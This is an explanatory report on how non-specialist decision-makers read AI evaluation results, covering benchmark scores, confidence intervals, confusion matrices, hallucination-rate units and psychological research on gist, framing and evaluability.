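# How non-specialist decision-makers read technical AI evaluation results, and which ways of presenting them have been tested

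## What AI evaluations report and who has to act on them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how often it fails, or what harm it could cause. Developers evaluate their own models, and universities, testing firms and government institutes also run evaluations. The result is usually a number. Many people who must act on it have no training in machine learning, such as procurement officers choosing between two chatbots, hospital managers deciding whether to switch on a diagnostic tool, regulators, and judges. Some researchers argue that a precise number without context can leave these decision-makers less sure what to do, because it can be interpreted in several ways that call for different decisions.

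### The usual outputs

Most of the numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's research centre, reviews about 100 publications critical of benchmarking. In it, a benchmark consists of a test dataset, which typically pairs each input with a desired output, and a metric, which is the rule for scoring the model's outputs. The metric usually yields a single score. A model that answers 400 of 500 questions correctly scores 80%. The error rate can be the remaining 20%, but evaluators often count only one kind of error, such as invented facts or missed cases, and then the two figures no longer add up to 100%.

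*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators typically publish benchmark results on leaderboards, which rank the models. A ranking alone doesn't show whether first place leads second by ten points or by a tenth of a point.

Whether a small gap means anything depends partly on the confidence interval, a range that expresses how far the score might have moved had the evaluator happened to draw other questions of the same kind. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions, the standard 95% interval is *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 400 right out of 500 that comes to about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. A rival model with 82% falls inside it, and a buyer who picks the rival for its two-point lead may be paying for luck. (If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question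 by question can separate them more finely than this.)

The interval covers only random sampling error. It doesn't show whether the questions resemble the buyer's work or whether the answer key is right. *Benchmarks 101* (Aspen Digital, 2025), a primer for journalists and policymakers, gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. Researchers found that the answer key was wrong or unsupportable for about 30% of its biology and chemistry questions, a share much larger than a margin of three or four points.

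A risk tier is a category, such as "high-risk", that brings duties or restrictions with it. Regulators and developers assign tiers on several grounds, which can include test results. A tier is the easiest output for a hurried reader to act on because its consequences are already set. But where a tier rests on a score, someone chose the cut-off. Schwartz and colleagues observe that benchmarks are used in setting minimum performance thresholds but rarely define what performance is adequate for a given policy purpose. Other outputs have their own units. For example, the evaluation organisation METR reports a time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time.

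### Who decides what

Schwartz and colleagues say that benchmark results underpin the design, procurement and oversight of AI systems. Procurement is the simplest case, because a buyer can compare two products by their scores. A manager deploying a product also needs to know how it will behave with their own patients or customers. Aspen Digital gives an example from dermatology. Many leading AI models for skin disease score highly on images from the widely used International Skin Imaging Collaboration dataset. But when one group of researchers tested popular models on a different benchmark, which splits the results by skin tone, performance dropped significantly on darker skin. How well the overall score predicts a model's performance at a clinic therefore depends on the skin tones of its patients.

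Regulators have begun to write benchmarks into law. Eriksson and colleagues, writing in early 2025, read the European Union's AI Act as giving benchmarks a significant role in showing that high-risk systems meet its requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Benchmarks also affect which general-purpose models the Act treats as carrying systemic risk. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to matter, too, for the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act require of the largest platforms.

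Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the known or potential error rate of a technique is one of the factors United States federal judges consider before admitting scientific testimony. If the technique is a face-recognition program, the judge has to know which kind of error the rate measures, because a wrong match and a missed match have very different consequences for a defendant.

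### Four counts behind one percentage

Evaluators separate such errors with a confusion matrix, a table that counts each type of correct and incorrect answer given by a classifier, which is any system that sorts cases into classes. Suppose a company wants a filter that stops harmful requests before they reach its chatbot. It tests one on 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. The filter catches 9 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 89 harmless ones.

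| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 9 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) | 10 |
| Harmless request | 89 (false positives) | 901 (true negatives) | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The filter handled 9 + 901 = 910 requests correctly, so its accuracy is 91%. Only 9 of its 98 flags are right, about 9%, so an employee who reviews them will read nearly eleven flagged requests for every harmful one. A filter that flagged nothing would be correct on the 990 harmless requests and have an accuracy of 99%.

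All these figures are correct. Someone worried about harm will look at the 9 out of 10 caught, which specialists call recall or sensitivity. Someone paying the reviewers will look at the 9 out of 98, which specialists call precision. The 89 out of 990 matters to customers, since roughly one harmless request in eleven gets blocked.

Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are, which a buyer can easily miss. Suppose the vendor tested the same filter on 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, and its error rates on harmful and harmless requests stayed the same. It would catch 450 of the 500 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 45 of the 500 harmless ones. Accuracy would barely change, at 90.5%, but 450 of the 495 flags, or 91%, would be correct, compared with 9% in the company's own traffic. The vendor could truthfully report both its accuracy and precision figures, and a buyer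 might then expect one false alarm for every ten harmful requests caught. In the company's traffic, the filter would raise about ten false alarms for each harmful request it caught.

### Eleven per cent of what

Language models raise a further difficulty because it is often unclear what unit a reported percentage counts. In the March 2026 white paper *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters object that a figure such as an "11% hallucination rate" rarely indicates "11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions". A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact.

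An office might get 200 answers a week from a chatbot, each containing ten factual statements. If the evaluator counted answers and found at least one error in 11% of them, the office should expect 22 faulty answers a week.

If the evaluator counted statements, then 220 of the week's 2,000 statements are wrong, and the number of faulty answers depends on how the errors are spread. If each statement has an 11% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all ten statements in an answer are right is 0.89¹⁰, or about 0.31. About 69% of the answers, or about 138 a week, would then contain an error. Independence is a strong assumption, since a model that misunderstands a question may well get several statements wrong together. Depending on how the errors cluster, the number of faulty answers could be anywhere from 22 to all 200.

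A reported result has interpretive ambiguity when it fits several readings that would lead to different decisions, so ambiguity depends on the decision as well as the result. If a result could mean either 22 or 138 faulty answers a week, a manager who wants a chatbot for rough internal drafts might accept it at 22 and turn it down at 138. A law firm that would refuse the chatbot even at 22 faces no such ambiguity, because both readings lead to refusal.

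The 11% is also a low-context number, meaning a figure given without explaining what the evaluator counted, under which conditions, compared with what, or what follows from it. Naming the unit would settle the choice between 22 and about 138, but it would leave the other questions open. The evaluator may have picked questions that models often get wrong, in which case the office's routine questions could produce far fewer errors. The reader also doesn't know whether staff answering the same questions by hand would have made mistakes in 15% of their answers or in 2%.

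Test conditions can include how much money is spent on computing. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score highly on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. A customer with an ordinary subscription has no reason to expect that level of performance.

### The claim and what stands behind it

In their white paper for the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), Schwartz and Waters say that decision-makers rarely suffer from a lack of technical detail. They add that "reliance on low-context, highly technical outputs can *increase* interpretive ambiguity", which makes it harder for decision-makers to know what to do with the information. They say leaders often most need help turning complicated signals into simple "gists" about value and risk. A gist is the bottom-line meaning a person takes from information.

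The white paper does not say what the "increase" is relative to. A bare 11% is plainly more ambiguous than the same number with its context, but not as obviously more ambiguous than no number at all. If the test resembles the office's own work, 11% implies at least 22 faulty answers a week, whichever unit the evaluator used and however the errors fall. Before seeing the figure, the manager could not have ruled out two, or none. So a low-context number can narrow the possibilities and still do harm, for instance when a reader settles on one interpretation without noticing that there was another. That reader would not report feeling unsure, so a study that only asked people how confident they were would miss the problem.

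Schwartz and Waters cite two works for the claim about ambiguity: *How reasoning, judgment, and decision making are colored by gist-based intuition* (Corbin and colleagues, 2015) and *A scientific theory of gist communication and misinformation resistance* (Reyna, 2021). They cite three more for the need for gists: *A theory of medical decision making and health* (Reyna, 2008), the three-page *Who Makes the Decision, How, and Why* (Edelson and Reyna, 2024), and the review *Risk Perception and Communication* (Fischhoff, Bostrom and Quadrel, 1993).

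None of the five cited papers tested how people read AI evaluation results. They deal with medicine, public health and the psychology of judgement in general, and the 1993 review is older than nearly every benchmark now in use. The evidence is also narrower than five citations suggest, because Valerie Reyna, a psychologist at Cornell University, wrote or co-wrote four of them, and all four apply fuzzy-trace theory, an account of memory and decision-making that she helped to develop.

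The citations are still relevant. In the 2021 article, Reyna tries to explain why people often know the facts and still make decisions that seem contrary to them, using cases such as antibiotics, vaccination and global warming. If she is right about how people handle information in general, there is no obvious reason why a hallucination rate should be an exception. But her argument supports the claim that facts alone often fail to guide a decision, not the claim that a bare benchmark score leaves an official worse off than no score. Testing that would require showing scores to officials.

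Two other references in the white paper are less relevant. Schwartz and Waters cite a 2020 paper on machine-learning methods by D'Amour and colleagues to support the observation that models with similar scores can behave very differently across groups and settings, so that evidence concerns models and not readers. They later cite a study of how professional designers use image generators to support the remark that one accuracy figure can hide wide differences between contexts.

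The white paper omits some closer precedents. *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (Broniatowski, 2019) applies fuzzy-trace theory to the reports that intelligence analysts write for decision-makers. It argues that analysts trying to inform their readers fully may include precise figures, legal definitions and lists of facts without context, and that the bottom-line meaning often gets lost. This is nearly the same as the FRAME claim, but about another kind of expert, and it too rests on a review of the theory. There is also at least one experiment with an automated system. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) compared raw metrics with a gist version of the same output.

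Schwartz and Waters have a commercial interest in finding existing evaluations inadequate, because that gives organisations a reason to buy new ones. Both belong to Civitaas Insights, which manages FRAME, while Virginia State University hosts it. Through FRAME's paid tiers, organisations can sponsor trials of AI systems in their own line of work, commission specialised panels of participants, and license detailed metrics. The white paper describes a strict firewall that keeps sponsors away from methods, analysis and publication decisions, which protects the results of a given trial but does not remove this incentive.

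Schwartz and Waters are mainly concerned with missing evidence, which is a somewhat different problem from unclear reporting. An evaluator knows whether 11% refers to answers or statements and could print that in one line. But no benchmark records how many of the errors an office's staff would notice and correct, and better wording cannot supply that information. Schwartz and Waters grant that dashboards and training can help people interpret scores, but argue that these cannot replace observation of how people use AI at work. To provide it, FRAME plans to observe large panels of users and publish the results as "decision-ready" indicators, including rates of error and rework. Those indicators will also be numbers, and the white paper reports no test of whether leaders read them any better than they read benchmark scores.

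## Theory: people decide on the meaning they take from a number

The FRAME claim about low-context numbers rests on fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna and the psychologist Charles Brainerd began to develop around 1990 from research on memory. Psychologists of language already distinguished gists from verbatim representations, which are memories of exact words or numbers. They assumed that people extract the meaning from the wording and then gradually forget the wording. In *A new intuitionism*, Reyna (2012) argues that people instead store gist and verbatim representations separately and roughly in parallel.

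Some of the evidence comes from experiments with sentences. People who have read "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table" often later recognise "The bird is under the table", which they never saw. If people derived the gist from the remembered wording, those who remembered the original sentences should also be more likely to accept the new one. Reyna and her colleague Kiernan found no such link when they tested people shortly after reading. They did find one a week later, because by then people were judging both kinds of sentence by their gist.

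A reader can therefore remember a score without knowing what it means, and a quiz that asks people to repeat the score will not show whether they understand it. Researchers who use the theory ask less precise questions. In *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, for instance, people rated the overall risk of a flu vaccine as none, low, medium or high.

### The simplest distinction that separates the options

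People can take several meanings, or gists, from the same number. The crudest gists are categorical, such as "some" or "none". Ordinal gists, such as "more" or "less", are comparisons, and finer distinctions follow, up to the exact figures. According to Reyna, most adults start with the crudest distinction and move to a more precise one only when the first doesn't separate their options.

The Allais paradox, a puzzle in decision theory, illustrates this. People choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. In a second choice, an 89% chance of $1 million is replaced in both options with an 89% chance of nothing. That leaves an 11% chance of $1 million against a 10% chance of $5 million, and many people now prefer the chance of $5 million. Under expected utility theory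 this is inconsistent, because both options changed in the same way. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (Reyna, 2018) explains the switch by the simple categories people use to compare the options. In the first choice, they compare some money with a gamble that might bring none. In the second, both options might bring none, so that distinction no longer helps and people compare more money with less.

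According to this theory, people treat zero as different in kind from every other quantity. If that carries over to AI evaluations, a report of no harmful answers in 200 trials will make a very different impression from a report of one. Yet the two results are statistically close. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% if testers found no harmful answers, and a little over 2% if they found one.

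The same number can have a different gist in different contexts. Reyna points out that a 20% chance of rain is low and a 20% chance of a heart attack is high. Broniatowski (2021) applies the idea to machine learning in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He imagines several classifiers that detect malicious behaviour online. One has an accuracy of 52.4%. A computer scientist who knows that there are only two possible answers, both equally common, will conclude that it has "essentially no" predictive accuracy, since a coin flip gets 50%. Another scores 26.7%. A novice would call it the worst of the group, but an expert would see that reversing all its answers gives an accuracy of 73.3%.

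Someone without this background can repeat "52.4%" correctly and still not know whether it is high. On a task with 100 equally likely answers, guessing would get 1%, and 52.4% would be impressive. The theory attributes interpretive ambiguity to several gists fitting the same verbatim figure. Readers need background knowledge to choose among them. Without it, they may be left with the bare figure or may borrow a category from elsewhere, such as school marks. The theory doesn't predict which category a particular procurement officer will borrow, so finding out requires asking procurement officers.

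Experts can also take the wrong gist, as the NIST example happens to show. Broniatowski gives the classifier an accuracy of 52.4%, a precision of 0.834 and a recall of 0.637. These figures are invented and cannot all be true together. With that precision and recall, a classifier sorting 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless cases would catch 637 of the malicious ones and wrongly flag about 127 of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 75.5%. No mix of cases would bring the accuracy below about 56%. An expert who stopped at "essentially no accuracy" would have dismissed the classifier without noticing that its other scores were inconsistent with that conclusion.

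### The disease problem with parts removed

The main test of the theory uses a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and the reader must choose between two programmes. Some readers learn that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second offers a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Other readers see the same programmes described in terms of deaths. With the first, 400 people will die, while the second carries a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will.

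On average 200 people survive under every option, but the wording changes what people choose, which psychologists call a framing effect. In the original experiment, 72% chose the sure option when it was described as 200 people being "saved", and 22% chose it when it was described as 400 people who would "die". *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63% chose the sure option under the "saved" wording and 41% under the "die" wording.

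Tversky and Kahneman explained the effect with prospect theory, in which each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. In a common version, the value of saving *x* lives is *x*^0.88. Saving 600 people is then worth about 2.63 times as much as saving 200, and a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth about 0.88 times as much as saving 200 for certain, so the theory predicts that people will choose the sure option. By the same formula, 600 deaths are about 1.43 times as bad as 400, and a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths is about 0.95 times as bad as 400 certain deaths, so it predicts that people will choose the gamble. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.) The chance of saving nobody doesn't affect this calculation because, as *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) notes, such zero parts add nothing to an option's overall value.

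In fuzzy-trace theory, the zero part of the gamble causes the whole effect. Readers of the "saved" version compare "some people will be saved" with "some will be saved or none will", and take the sure option to avoid "none". Readers of the "die" version gamble because "none" is now the good outcome. Reyna therefore predicts that deleting the zero part will make the effect vanish, and that keeping only the zero part will make it grow. Deleting the zero part better separates this theory from prospect theory. When only the zero part remains, prospect theory, taken literally, makes the gamble worth nothing and so also predicts a large effect.

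DeKay, a psychologist at Ohio State University who isn't in Reyna's group, tested these versions and others on 1,697 adults in the United States (*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, 2026). Each person read four scenarios, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often people chose the gamble.

| Version of the problem | Gain wording ("saved") | Loss wording ("die") |
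|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Zero part of the gamble removed | 36.7% | 29.6% |
| Only the zero part of the gamble left | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| Both options described in full | 25.0% | 34.9% |

The standard effect was 24 percentage points. It disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when the zero part was removed, and it grew to 71 points when only the zero part was left. Reyna predicted both results, but a simpler account also fits them. An option described only as a 2/3 chance that nobody will be saved mentions nothing good, and people may avoid it for that reason alone.

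The last row is a problem for the theory. Here the sure option read, in effect, "200 people are saved and 400 are not", so both options mentioned something good and something bad. Under fuzzy-trace theory, the competing comparisons then cancel out, so the wording should make no difference. Earlier studies, mostly small, had usually found no difference. DeKay found a statistically significant ten-point gap among 477 people, which matched the result of a smaller experiment he had run earlier with a co-author.

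He also had trouble working out what the theory predicts. Broniatowski and Reyna had published a formal version of it, but they hadn't said how people compare "400 people will not be saved" with "no people will be saved". On one reading of their rules, saving nobody is the better of the two. DeKay therefore had to test three versions. All of them fitted the choices reasonably well, and so did several rival models. The model that fitted best overall scores each description by how good or bad it sounds, giving −1 to "no people will be saved" and only −0.23 to "400 people will not be saved". DeKay added this model after planning the study, so its success is somewhat weaker evidence, although it also did best on his earlier data. He credits fuzzy-trace theory with introducing categories into the explanation of framing, and suggests that the field now needs more continuous measures.

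Other researchers outside Reyna's circle doubt that one theory can explain framing effects. Kühberger, a psychologist at the University of Salzburg who has studied framing since the 1990s, concludes that the effects have no single source. He cites a 2023 study by Huizenga and colleagues, which compared four formal models and found that most people's choices fitted a mixture of them.

Evaluators can learn only a limited amount from the disease problem, also because its options are equal on average. A reader who does the arithmetic gets a tie and has to decide on some other basis, whereas a buyer choosing between error rates of 2% and 6% does not. Fuzzy-trace theory, like almost any theory, predicts that the buyer will notice that one rate is lower and choose accordingly.

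### Whether "200" means exactly 200

David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, argues that experimenters and their readers understand the numbers differently. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment in which he gave people a version of the problem about 600 people in a war-torn region, then asked what they had taken "200" or "400" to mean. Of the readers, 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so people who read the options this way can choose differently when the wording changes without contradicting themselves. Mandel found the framing effect only among people who read the numbers as "at least".

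Context changed how people read the number. When he spelled out that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the share who read 200 as "at least 200" fell to 24%, and 59% now read it as exact. When he explained in another experiment that only 200 doses of vaccine were available, 71% took "200 will be saved" to mean at most 200.

In one of his experiments, Mandel added the word "exactly" to the sure option, and the gap between the "save" and "die" wordings shrank from 32 points to 16. In *Exactly* (2013), the behavioural scientists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson note that this drop was not statistically significant with about 38 people in each group. They reran the experiment with about 98 in each group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the word for years when he ran the problem in class. In two of those years combined, 63% chose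 the sure option when it was worded as saving exactly 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was worded as letting exactly 400 die.

Chick, Reyna and Corbin answered Mandel differently. They trained people to fill in the missing half of each option, so that "200 saved" also meant "400 not saved", and still found the framing effect. Summing up this work, DeKay thinks one-sided ambiguity may be enough to produce a framing effect but does not seem necessary.

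So Mandel's explanation of the disease problem probably doesn't replace Reyna's, but it still matters for anyone who publishes numbers. If most readers in his experiment took a plain "200" to mean "at least 200", some buyers may take "catches 90% of harmful requests" as a guarantee of at least 90%, when the evaluator meant an average over one set of test questions. Those buyers would have misunderstood the number before forming any gist of it.

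### Why experts would rely on gist more

Reyna expects people to rely more on gist as they gain experience. She reports that preference for gist grows from childhood to adulthood, and considers the change from novice to expert similar. Broniatowski cites NASA engineers who sorted cargo missions into "costly" and "costless", and doctors who treated the possible need for antibiotics as a risk that was either present or absent.

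In 2014 Reyna and colleagues gave framing problems to US intelligence agents, who showed larger framing effects than college students did. The theory predicts this, but it means the experienced professionals were less consistent than the students. Relying on gist helps when the gist comes from knowledge of the subject, and people can apply little of that knowledge to an artificial choice between two programmes.

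If Reyna is right, the computer scientist and the procurement officer both base their decisions on a gist, even though the computer scientist can cope with the details. The computer scientist already has a suitable gist for 52.4%. Reyna says that people fall back on the literal information when they lack understanding, as patients do when they first receive a rare diagnosis. Some people who are good at arithmetic have a similar problem, because they calculate a ratio from the numbers in front of them even where the ratio makes no sense.

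### What an output means and how it came about

Broniatowski, an engineer at George Washington University, uses the theory to distinguish two terms that computer scientists often treat as synonyms. Explainability concerns how a system produced an output, while interpretability concerns what the output means to someone who has to make a decision. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

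Broniatowski's longer example is a program that advises a landlord to reject an applicant. An explanation might give the weights in the statistical model and show that the applicant's score fell below the cut-off. An interpretation would be that the applicant has no rental history, from which the applicant can also see what to do about it. Developers need explanations to find faults. He expects people who know their own field but not machine learning to find such explanations confusing, and recommends giving them no more detail than the decision requires.

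This is a useful warning to evaluators who respond to every complaint about unclear results by lengthening the methods section. But the two are harder to separate in an evaluation report than in a car. The manager can't work out what an "11% hallucination rate" means for the office without knowing whether it counts answers or statements, which is a detail of how the evaluator produced the number. Likewise, the expert's gist of the 52.4% classifier depended on knowing how many answers were possible and how common each was. Someone therefore has to pick out the technical details that determine what a result means.

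### When the bottom line is wrong

In his 2019 article on intelligence analysts, Broniatowski had already argued that experts should pick out the gist themselves. A policymaker told that analysts have 65% confidence in something may take that as low, moderate or high. Broniatowski wants agencies to train specialists who get the gist from experts in the relevant field, express it in words, and tie each detail to it.

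He discusses at length the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The rules on controlled goods classed tubes of this type of alloy as potentially nuclear if they were more than 75 mm wide, and these were 81 mm wide. In CIA tests, the tubes failed at between 96,000 and 100,100 revolutions per minute, just above the 90,000 at which a uranium centrifuge would run. An analyst who checked the figures against the rules would have classed the tubes as potentially nuclear. Nuclear engineers at the Department of Energy concluded that the tubes could not keep running at that speed. One expert compared them to a car engine that can briefly reach 6,500 revolutions per minute but could not keep that up on a drive across the country. A buyer makes a similar mistake by assuming that an AI product can keep doing what it did once in a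 test.

The case is awkward for Broniatowski's advice, though, because policymakers did get a gist. The CIA told them that Iraq probably wanted the tubes for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy thought this was credible but unlikely, and that the tubes were more likely meant for rockets. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency found the CIA's presentation very compelling, and its simpler message prevailed even though it was wrong. Broniatowski recognises that a categorical statement can drown out a more qualified one, and recommends that communicators look for an overarching gist when experts disagree. Here, that gist would have been that both uses were plausible, which is true but omits the Energy Department's most useful judgement, that rockets were the likelier use.

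### Who chooses the gist

A sender can also choose a gist to persuade the reader. Reyna approvingly cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wants public and private institutions to employ "meaning entrepreneurs" to improve people's behaviour. AI vendors can employ them too. For example, the seller of the request filter described earlier can say that it catches nearly everything harmful, while a critic can say that most of its alarms are false. Both gists may be accurate, but they lead buyers to different decisions.

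Readers draw conclusions from how a result is worded. Kühberger describes research by Sher and McKenzie, who argue that people tend to describe a thing by whichever property exceeds expectations. Someone who calls a cup half full probably expected it to be emptier. It is sensible to infer this from a colleague's wording, but a buyer who hears "91% accurate" from a salesperson and infers that 91% is better than usual has learned nothing, because the salesperson would have said it anyway. Broniatowski reports that systems which convey the gist increase trust, confidence and understanding, but a well-phrased false gist could also increase trust and confidence. Trials such as *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* are more informative because they measure the decisions people make.

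Even an honest sender has to make a value judgement. For the classifiers that detect malicious behaviour, Broniatowski says that wrongly removing an innocent person's account is much worse than missing a guilty one, so his expert picks a classifier that misses 38% of the malicious cases. Someone whose job is to protect children from harassment might well consider missed cases worse and call the same classifier unsafe.

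His medical example has the same difficulty. A program estimates that a patient with a sore throat has a 5% to 10% chance of a bacterial infection. He proposes the interpretation that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping, may cause side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. He grants that an experienced doctor might still prescribe them, on the gist that it is "better to be safe than sorry". That doctor would accept the estimate but weigh the patient's small risk against the risk to everyone else differently. Whoever writes the bottom line makes that judgment for the reader.

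Broniatowski recommends tailoring outputs to different users, taking account of their skills and personality, including numeracy and how much they enjoy mental effort. He reads the evidence as showing that such traits affect how people respond to framing. Kühberger, however, finds no consistent relationship between thinking styles and framing, and only small effects of numeracy. The case for matching a report to its readers' personalities is therefore weak. The case for matching it to their decisions doesn't depend on that evidence, because different errors matter for different decisions.

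## Theory: numbers without reference points, and experts who misjudge their readers

According to fuzzy-trace theory, readers need background knowledge to get the right gist from a number. The theory is less informative about which knowledge they need, or why the people who write evaluation reports so often leave it out. Research on evaluability, meaning how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad, addresses the first question by examining what readers have to compare a number with. For the second, research on expert-lay communication examines the writers, who often misjudge what their readers know.

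### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students at two Chicago universities to imagine that they were music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students priced both side by side, while others read that the shop had only one. These were their average offers, as Read the Sequences, a collection of online essays on reasoning, reports them:

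| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |

Most students can't judge whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with 10,000, but everybody knows that a torn cover is a defect. Hsee hypothesizes that people judging an option alone rely on whatever they find easy to evaluate, and that harder attributes gain weight once people can compare. The data support this change in weight better than the odder claim that people prefer the smaller dictionary when they see only one. The reversal between the two conditions was highly significant, but the $4 gap among students who saw a single dictionary could have been chance (p = 0.1).

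Fuzzy-trace theory could also explain this result. "Torn" against "intact" is a categorical distinction, while readers can judge "more entries" only when they see two dictionaries. But Hsee predicts that a single sentence about the usual range of values should remove the reversal, which doesn't obviously follow from Reyna's theory.

He tested this on 202 students with two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. Every student read that lower distortion means better sound quality. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average offers. Students who saw both changers offered $228 for the one with better sound and $204 for the other. Students who saw only one changer offered $212 if it was the one with better sound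 and $256 if it was the one that held 20 discs.

Other students also read that distortion in most CD changers ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. They offered more for the changer with better sound both when they saw the two side by side ($222 against $186) and when they saw only one ($222 against $177). Adding the range lowered offers for the changer with poor sound by $79 when students saw it alone. Yet on a scale from 1 ("I don't have any idea") to 4 ("I have a clear idea"), students who read the range rated their grasp of the distortion figure at only 2.53 on average, compared with 1.98 among students who did not. Asking readers only how well they understood the number would have missed most of the benefit.

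If the same thing happens with AI products, a manager who reads one vendor's report will decide mostly on the price or the demonstration and give the error rate little weight. The same manager might rank two products in the opposite order after seeing both reports together.

Giving context for only one number can also mislead readers. Hsee showed 98 students televisions rated for clarity and warranty, and told them only that higher was better. One television had 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other had 40 and 18. Some students saw both televisions and others saw only one. Both groups offered more for the first television, although the difference was not significant among those who saw only one. Hsee then explained that the warranty rating was a number of months, but added nothing about clarity. Students who saw both still offered more for the television with the clearer picture,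 but those who saw only one now leaned towards the one with the longer warranty. An evaluator who translates running costs into dollars per month but leaves the hallucination rate unexplained may likewise push buyers towards the cheaper product.

### One test score with three amounts of context

The dictionaries and CD changers each differed in two respects, but Hsee and colleagues also ran an experiment with a single number, the closest match to a benchmark score. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant, Jane, as if they were university admissions officers. Jane had taken an "Academic Potential Exam" in her own country, and the students read that the exam was a good measure of potential and that higher scores were better. Her score was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400, depending on the version. Some students knew nothing else about the exam, some knew the average score (1,250), and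 some knew the worst and best scores (1,100 and 1,400). The table shows how they rated her potential, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good).

| What the students knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

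Without context, the lowest and highest scores produced ratings only 0.7 points apart, a difference that could have been due to chance. With the range, the gap was 5.3 points. With the average, students distinguished sharply between 1,200 and 1,300, which lie on either side of it, but hardly at all between 1,100 and 1,200.

Students in the top row understood the number as well as the others did. Hsee and colleagues compare them to a traveller abroad who learns that a hotel room costs $50 a night and knows what $50 is worth, but not whether that is a good price in that country. So an evaluator can explain clearly what a score measures and still leave the reader unable to judge it.

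The experiment also bears on interpretive ambiguity. Hsee and colleagues assume that people with no reference point will on average rate a value as neutral, perhaps with wide disagreement. Their test statistics suggest that most students who lacked context gave middling ratings. The implied standard deviation is about 1.3 points in the top row, much the same as in the other two, so the average near 5 doesn't seem to hide one group that found 1,300 impressive and another that found it poor. However, these students had just read that they had "no idea" of the distribution of scores. An official reading a benchmark result gets no such warning and may feel that 80% needs no explanation.

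### A score beside a human baseline

Evaluators often supply a reference point by testing people on the same questions. In 2023 Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Their best result with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was 39%, which on its own looks like a failing school mark. The model also looked weak compared with people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field, who scored 65%. But it did better than skilled people from other fields, who scored 34% even with web access and more than half an hour per question. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

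The ratings of Jane suggest that readers given only the experts' score of 65% would see a large difference between models scoring 63% and 67%, even though it might be due to chance, and a much smaller difference between models scoring 67% and 90%. A human baseline helps a reader who wants to know whether a model is better than a person at these questions. A buyer choosing among several models that all beat the baseline needs the range of current scores instead.

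Percentages make this harder because a reader may assume that scores run from 0 to 100, when on GPQA the useful range starts at 25. Whoever chooses the range also influences the judgement. In an example from Hsee and colleagues, two applicants who score 590 and 610 on the GMAT, an entrance test for business schools, will seem further apart to someone who hears that scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who hears 400 to 800. A vendor with a two-point lead therefore has a reason to prefer the narrower range.

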